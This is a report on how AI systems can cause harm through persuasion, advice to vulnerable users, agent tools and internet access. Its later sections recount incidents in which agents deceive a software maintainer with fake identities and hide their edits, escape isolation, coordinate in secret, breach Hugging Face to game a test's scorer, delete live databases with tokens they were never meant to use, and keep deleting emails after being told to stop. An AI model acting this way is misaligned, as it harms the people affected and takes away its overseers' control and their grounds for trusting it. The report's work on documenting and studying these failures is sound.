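A campaign could send a short text instead of holding a conversation, which would take less effort from the reader but also be less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The people who read those messages, like those who had the conversations, were taking part in a survey, so they were unusually attentive.

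The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the later political experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

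For the imaginary campaign, a shift of 1.9 points among 1% of the million averages about 0.02 points across the whole million. But the campaign could avoid much of the decay by holding its conversations in the last week before an election, and a very small number of voters may decide a close election.

Each participant also heard only one side. In a real campaign, opponents would reply, and two equally persuasive AI systems might largely cancel each other out. A side without access to a good model would be at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both sides depend on the same few models, the companies that supply those models gain influence, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

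These obstacles are smaller for a chatbot that people already use. It does not need to catch their attention, because they open it themselves, often every day. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last or add up. The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may trust it more than a stranger. The later section on combined channels covers whether that trust could help a text-only system persuade people to give it wider access.

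### Users in distress

A chatbot with so many users will talk to many people in crisis, even if they are a tiny share of the total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.15% show possible signs of dependence, which can mean becoming attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

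The Decoder, a news site, multiplied these rates by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of emotional dependence. These groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

The estimates are also rough because, when a condition is rare, even a very accurate detector flags many people who do not have it. In an invented example, 400,000 of the 800 million users have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80% of them, or 320,000. It also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, which adds about 240,000 people. The total is 560,000, the same as The Decoder's figure, but over 40% of those people do not have the symptoms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

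More importantly, these are signs of distress, not of harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been ill without it, and someone in crisis at three in the morning may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. The conversation might lead that person to see a doctor or to delay seeing one. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use a chatbot, or track whether users get better or worse.

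OpenAI can more easily measure how often ChatGPT's replies fall short of its own standards, which it reviewed with outside clinicians. It estimates that an update to GPT-5, then the default model, reduced such replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. On a test of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

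For ordinary use, OpenAI reported how much bad replies had fallen but not how often they still occur, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still receive one. Each week, 1.2 million people have conversations that suggest suicidal planning, so if one in a hundred of them received a bad reply, that would be 12,000 people. A therapist with a bad habit may harm a few dozen patients, while a flaw in a popular chatbot can reach people worldwide on the same day.

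### The wrongful-death lawsuits

The clearest allegations that a chatbot contributed to deaths come from lawsuits. In 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his life. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to Adam's misuse of the product. Another suit concerns a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis and failed to direct him to professional help. The widow of a man who died in a mass shooting at Florida State University has also sued, alleging that the chatbot enabled the attack.

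The number of cases is still growing. OpenAI reports that a California court has grouped several of the mental-health cases into a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight US states have also filed suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers.

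Later that October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI over medical advice. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that Wan worried her anti-seizure medicine was affecting her speech as she prepared for job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a day-by-day schedule for stopping within about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February, about two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

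Wan's neurologist told *The New York Times* that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off the medicine. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model, which it has withdrawn. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan is thought to have died.

The Wan family argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI knew how to set a limit that users cannot override and should have set one for prescription medicines. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI's rules for its models set such a limit on reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. A similar limit for prescription medicines might also block useful answers, and more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT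 about health and wellness.

No court had ruled on the allegations in Wan's case when the suit became public, and OpenAI had not yet responded in court. It is hard to establish whether someone who was already suicidal would have died without the chatbot. This may be easier when a person followed specific advice, as Wan's parents allege, although epilepsy sometimes kills people who take their medicine as prescribed. The lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is, because families sue over the worst outcomes and people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line have no reason to sue.

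### When an employee follows bad advice

Wan controlled only her own treatment, but an employee who follows an AI's advice may control systems that affect millions of people.

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw Meta's incident report, the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. Futurism reported that this gave engineers access for almost two hours to large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta classed the incident as a SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

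A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and that further checks would have prevented the exposure. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the internal report mentioned other, unspecified causes, so the wrong answer may not have caused the exposure on its own. A source told reporters there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

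Meta's defence also describes how an agent can act through people. The agent did not need permission to change who could see the data, because someone who had that permission made the change for it. A company that lists only the accounts an agent holds will miss this kind of reach, so it also has to ask who reads the agent's output and what those readers can change.

By posting its answer directly on the forum, the agent also removed a check and put its advice in front of everyone who read the thread. The engineer who consulted it might otherwise have spotted the mistake, or asked a colleague, before passing the answer on. Companies often rely on a person to review an AI's output before anything happens, but in this case the person who could have caught the error acted on the advice.

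### Payment, deception and pressure

Someone who would not take an AI's advice may still do what it pays for. An agent with an email account and a payment card could advertise an errand as any small business does. The worker would not need to believe anything the agent said, or even know that the client was an AI. An agent could also divide a job among several people, with one collecting a parcel and another renting a storage unit, without any of them knowing what the errands are for. The agent's budget limits this kind of recruitment, and human labour is expensive compared with AI output. The canvassers in the 2026 persuasion study, for example, cost £140 an hour each.

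AI agents have already tried lying to real people. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

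In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who review every change that outsiders propose, and used several fake identities it had created to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files directly to people, with messages meant to persuade them to run the code. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

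AISI has found no evidence that the attempts caused harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had had up to three days to contact people.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete the exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. The mistake does not fully explain their behavior, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had what they needed. AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that believed the maintainer was part of a simulation would have misjudged its situation, but the maintainer would have faced the same pressure.

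AISI reports that about one in five runs with Mythos 5 included an action of this kind. That rate is a poor guide to other settings. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The public also cannot use these models in the form that AISI tested. The incident still shows that an agent can deceive people in pursuit of an ordinary goal, even when nobody has suggested deception.

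Persuasion probably works less well on people who can verify a claim themselves and would bear the consequences of getting it wrong. This may explain why the maintainer refused, even though AI did better than world-champion debaters in the persuasion experiments. Participants in those experiments were giving an opinion on a political issue, which had no consequences for them and which they couldn't check during the chat. A maintainer can read the code to see what it does, and expects some strangers to have bad intentions.

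However, an agent can keep trying. If each maintainer has a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that approaches 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one who agrees. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier to back them up.

### What the recruited person is able to do

Even a willing person can only do what their access and skill allow. The Meta employee had both, and needed only one wrong answer. The opposite case is someone who wants to do something difficult but has never done anything like it.

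Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers chose laboratory tasks that resemble work with a potential for misuse and gave participants eight weeks to complete them without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hinder participants.

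Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is well within what chance could produce. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

Several findings suggest that participants were limited by their own skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos, unlike written answers, can show how a skilled person does the task. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. The models also made mistakes, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

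AI may still have made a difference in the trial. People in the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it may have more than doubled it.

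So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even a modest improvement at each step can matter. If a novice has a 75% chance of getting each step of a ten-step procedure right, the chance of completing all ten is 5.6%. If AI raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the chance of completing the procedure nearly doubles, to 10.7%. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size.

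The trial also ran from June to August 2025 and tested the models of that time. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality, because it supplied a working laboratory and all the materials. Someone acting alone would have to obtain them, including from companies that screen DNA orders.

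The result also does not apply to a trained biologist, who can tell which answers are correct and use them. An AI that has to work through people can therefore do the most when they already have the skill and access, and lack only the idea or the reason to act.

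## Acting through the accounts and tools it is given

An agent with its own accounts doesn't need to find a person with the right access. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that a couple of years ago chatbots only answered questions, whereas current products also run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications.

### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text, so another program has to carry out the actions the text describes. Before the payment agent from the earlier example starts work, its developer gives the model a written list that describes each tool and the details it needs, such as an account number and an amount for the payment tool.

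The model reads an invoice and writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format. The request names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the amount, $1,200. The program that runs the model recognises the format and may check the request against a list of permitted tools or ask someone to approve it. The program then adds the company's credentials and sends the request to the bank, which checks the credentials and the balance and moves the money. The program returns the bank's confirmation to the model as text, and the model writes its next request.

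Files and messages work the same way. To change a file, the model writes the file's name and new contents, and the program overwrites the old version. To send an email, it writes an address and a message, and a mail server delivers them. If the model writes $12,000 instead of $1,200 for a payment, the later steps run exactly as before, because the bank has no invoice to check the amount against.

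Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces a real request that deleted a company's live database. The request contained the web address of Railway, the company's cloud provider; a token, a string of characters that works like a password; and an instruction to delete one storage volume, identified by its number. Railway's system ran the instruction just as it would have for a program the customer had written. It confirmed that the token was valid but had no way to check whether anyone at the company wanted the deletion.

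A payment tool can only make payments, but some tools accept almost any instruction. A command-line tool runs any command the model writes, and a browser tool can click any button on any site where the user is logged in. To find the scope of an agent with such tools, its owner has to list every account and file the computer can reach.

### Which tools agents use

Nobody keeps a complete list of agents' tools, but many developers publish the tools they build. For *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of AISI and the University of Oxford collected tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools, usually for a single service such as a calendar.

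Stein found 73,338 candidates on GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates, entries that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, and anything that was not an MCP server, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three types. Human experts who independently classified samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

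| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads data) | Search for tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analyses data or ideas) | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes something outside the agent) | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but action tools account for most downloads. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

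Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved tools that can act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were limited to a narrow purpose, such as reading from one database. Agents therefore seem to read mostly through narrow-purpose tools but often act through general-purpose ones.

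To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US survey of workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

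This method rates whole occupations, so it can miss a dangerous action within an ordinary job. Deleting a database is part of systems administration, but one deletion can stop a company's business. Finance is the main exception to the medium-stakes pattern. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

AI also helps build these tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents start making their own tools as they need them, public catalogues will show less of what agents can do.

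Downloads are a weak measure of use. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A developer who installs a server may use it a thousand times a day or never. The calculation also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs a file server only to read documents still adds to the count for editing them. The figures exclude companies' private tools and the ready-made connections inside chatbots.

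The figures probably overstate the share of software work. On Smithery, which counts uses more directly, IT tools made up 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads. The shift towards action tools is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact shares may reflect developers' experiments more than companies' everyday use.

### How often a person is involved

Download figures also can't show whether anyone checks what an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made with the company's models. For privacy reasons, Claude rated the calls and Anthropic's staff could not read them.

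About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper limit, because in Anthropic's own checks Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. If 0.8% of the 1,000 payment agents' 20,000 actions an hour were irreversible, they would take about 160 irreversible actions every hour. Irreversibility is also hard to judge from a tool call, because whether a deletion can be undone often depends on backups that the reader may not know about.

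People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users are switching from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, and argues that a rule requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

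That seems reasonable for software that a person can test before releasing it. But a user can only interrupt an action if they notice it before it finishes. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a database in much less time.

Anthropic's sample covers only its own models, and the company often cannot tell real actions from tests. For example, it does not know whether the cryptocurrency trades that agents ordered took place, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were security exercises. Software work made up nearly half of the calls, far less than its 90% share of downloads in Stein's study. Neither figure measures how many agents do each kind of work. In Anthropic's sample, for instance, an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times.

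### Deletions

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small maker of software for car-rental firms, lost the live database described in Abdelwahab's article. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests, when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. The deletion took about nine seconds.

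Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a token it had found in a file on the user's computer. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. An agent's access therefore includes any password or token it can read, even one that nobody meant it to use.

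PocketOS lost three months of reservations, along with new customer signups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. The ordinary backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway kept separate copies at another site and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive becoming involved. The disruption lasted 30 hours, so apparently most of that time passed before someone who could fix the problem knew about it.

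A person who made the same deletion in Railway's dashboard could easily have undone it, because Railway waited 48 hours before erasing anything deleted there. Deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to those as well.

The agent later told PocketOS's founder that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not describe what caused the mistake.

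Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The backup system had also failed, so editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be correct, since people decide what an agent can access and whether to test the backups.

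The mistakes at PocketOS and in Antipov's case were similar, but the permanent losses differed because of backups that had nothing to do with the model. Backups determine the recoverable share of the loss in the severity formula, and few owners know that share until they have to restore something.

Sometimes the owner notices in time but cannot stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, described on social media how an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting emails from her inbox. She had given it access to the inbox and told it to suggest what to delete, then wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

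Yue said her real inbox contained too much text for the model to process at once, so the agent had to shorten its record of their conversation and lost her instruction to wait. It could still delete messages because its access to her email account had not changed. It isn't clear how many of the messages she recovered, though email services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks.

### The outages at Amazon

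Deleting the wrong thing can also interrupt a service that other companies use. Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. The tool reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding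 agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change but in this case had its operator's permissions.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The wrong settings explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might never have considered deleting a working system to fix a fault. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this without published error rates for work done with and without them. In response to the incident, Amazon restricted access by requiring a second person's review before anyone can change live systems.

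In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. Fortune (2026) reports that during one of them, customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users complained of problems. An internal document described a "trend of incidents" over several months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that the worst outage lasted six hours. It also reports Amazon's position that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code did not cause that incident. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which SmarterX says an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. On that account, the harm came through a person, as in the Meta incident.

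### Speed, spending and trading halts

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted files at that rate, about 466 a second. Agents that make payments are too new to have produced a well-documented loss at that speed, but stock markets have used fast automated systems for decades.

The best-known failure, which involved no modern AI, happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The firm was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held a disused program, which the new orders accidentally switched on. The program was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough to fill an order, but an earlier change had broken the part that kept count, so it kept sending orders.

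According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 ordinary customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. The average loss was only about $115 per trade, so no single trade would have looked alarming, but Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million.

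Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old program there too and increased the losses. Their response shows that people under pressure can carry on after a mistake and make things worse. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to do this, while people stop and ask for help.

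Knight could not reverse the trades on its own, because each one involved another party. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to honor the rest. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor acquired it the following year.

Stock exchanges limit such damage by pausing trading automatically. Under the US rules introduced in 2013, a stock can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. If the price reaches the edge and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Trading across the whole market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

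A price band limits how far the price of each trade can be from the recent average. If a faulty program buys $10 million of a large company's stock in five minutes, it can overpay by at most about $500,000 relative to that average. The pause gives people time to find the fault before the program can trade that stock again. However, the band moves with the average, so the price can still drift a long way over an hour.

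Trading halts would not have saved Knight, because they limit price movements, not the number of trades. In 2012, trading in a stock paused if its price moved 10% within five minutes, except in the first 15 minutes of the day. Most of the 154 stocks never moved that far. Knight was repeatedly buying at the higher price sellers asked and selling at the lower price buyers offered, so it could lose a little on each trade even in a calm market.

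A limit on the total would have worked better. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion it did not own. At the average rate those positions grew, an enforced limit would have stopped the program in about one second.

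## Acting without authorization on other people's computers

Knight's faulty program lost a fortune, but it could only send orders to stock exchanges. An agent with an internet connection can send requests to any computer that accepts them, including computers whose owners have never heard of the agent. Its scope of action therefore depends partly on how well other people protect their systems.

People have used AI agents to break into other people's systems. Agents have also done so without being told to, by going beyond their task, usually while a developer was testing or training them. Better-behaved models could prevent the break-ins that nobody ordered, but an attacker can look for a model that follows orders.

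### What an internet connection adds

Unlike a payment tool, an internet connection gives an agent capabilities that nobody can fully list, because they change whenever someone leaves a password exposed. Most of them are what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities, which an agent gains by first obtaining something else, such as a password.

Passwords and tokens are often the easiest things to obtain because people publish them by mistake, for example inside a program they share. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token on its user's own computer, but agents can also find other people's tokens on the internet. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, one of its agents found 14 credentials for other people's accounts in a single public dataset.

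Organisations also run much of the same software. A flaw in one version of a popular program exposes everyone who has installed it, so an attacker who learns to exploit the flaw can do so hundreds of times. This is a common-cause failure like the ones described earlier, except that an attacker chooses when it happens.

Agents can also work in parallel and easily share what they find. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of finding a way into some system. Alone, it would need 1,000 hours on average, or about six weeks. If 700 agents search independently and share their results, one of them will find a way in after about 86 minutes on average, and then all 700 can use it. The real gain is probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to look in the same places.

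### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and intended the agents to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report states that agents reached the internet from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, was less involved.

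OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

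The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines managed together. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging platform. They went from one server to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

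The agents did all this to pass a test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but METR found that they were mainly trying to understand the program that would score them. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they broke into Hugging Face hoping to find clues to how that check worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never added such a check.

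Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. METR later read reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

The agents also divided up the work. One assigned jobs to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group. METR concludes that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The severity formula treats 700 agents as 700 times one agent, so it underestimates a group like this.

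METR's evidence has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of the review and could redact non-public information, although METR reports that any important redactions were disclosed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or a later break-in at OpenAI.

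### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared internal service. Staff find that agents have had administrator control of it and take it offline |
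| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the research model |

Staff fixed the flaws they found in early July, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered. They repaired the service and restarted the kind of test that had damaged it. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of these signals.

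The delay also had consequences inside OpenAI, where agents gained administrator control of part of the research infrastructure on 19 July. Some of these agents ran on a different model and regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping the earlier agents would not have been enough.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the incident as OpenAI losing control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but it had to rebuild the affected cluster.

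### What limited the damage

Hugging Face contained the attack on its own. According to its timeline, which Dubach draws on in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action occurred at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the agents' access ended on 13 July. The company's daily counts add up to 17,613 actions. OpenAI took another week to work out that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

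Luck may also have helped. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

Limited permissions stopped some of the agents from going further. One GPT-5.6 agent took over a server and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. Elsewhere, the agents found credentials that gave them much more access.

The agents' narrow aim probably did the most to limit the harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a live product. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorized release and no affected public files. Developers around the world download files from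 Hugging Face, so an attacker with the same access might have used it to reach their computers.

OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer than the agents in the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

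These results suggest that the test conditions made the breach much more likely. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attackers out of 700, and a single agent found the 14 credentials that the others then shared.

### Medicare and more than 100 other organisations

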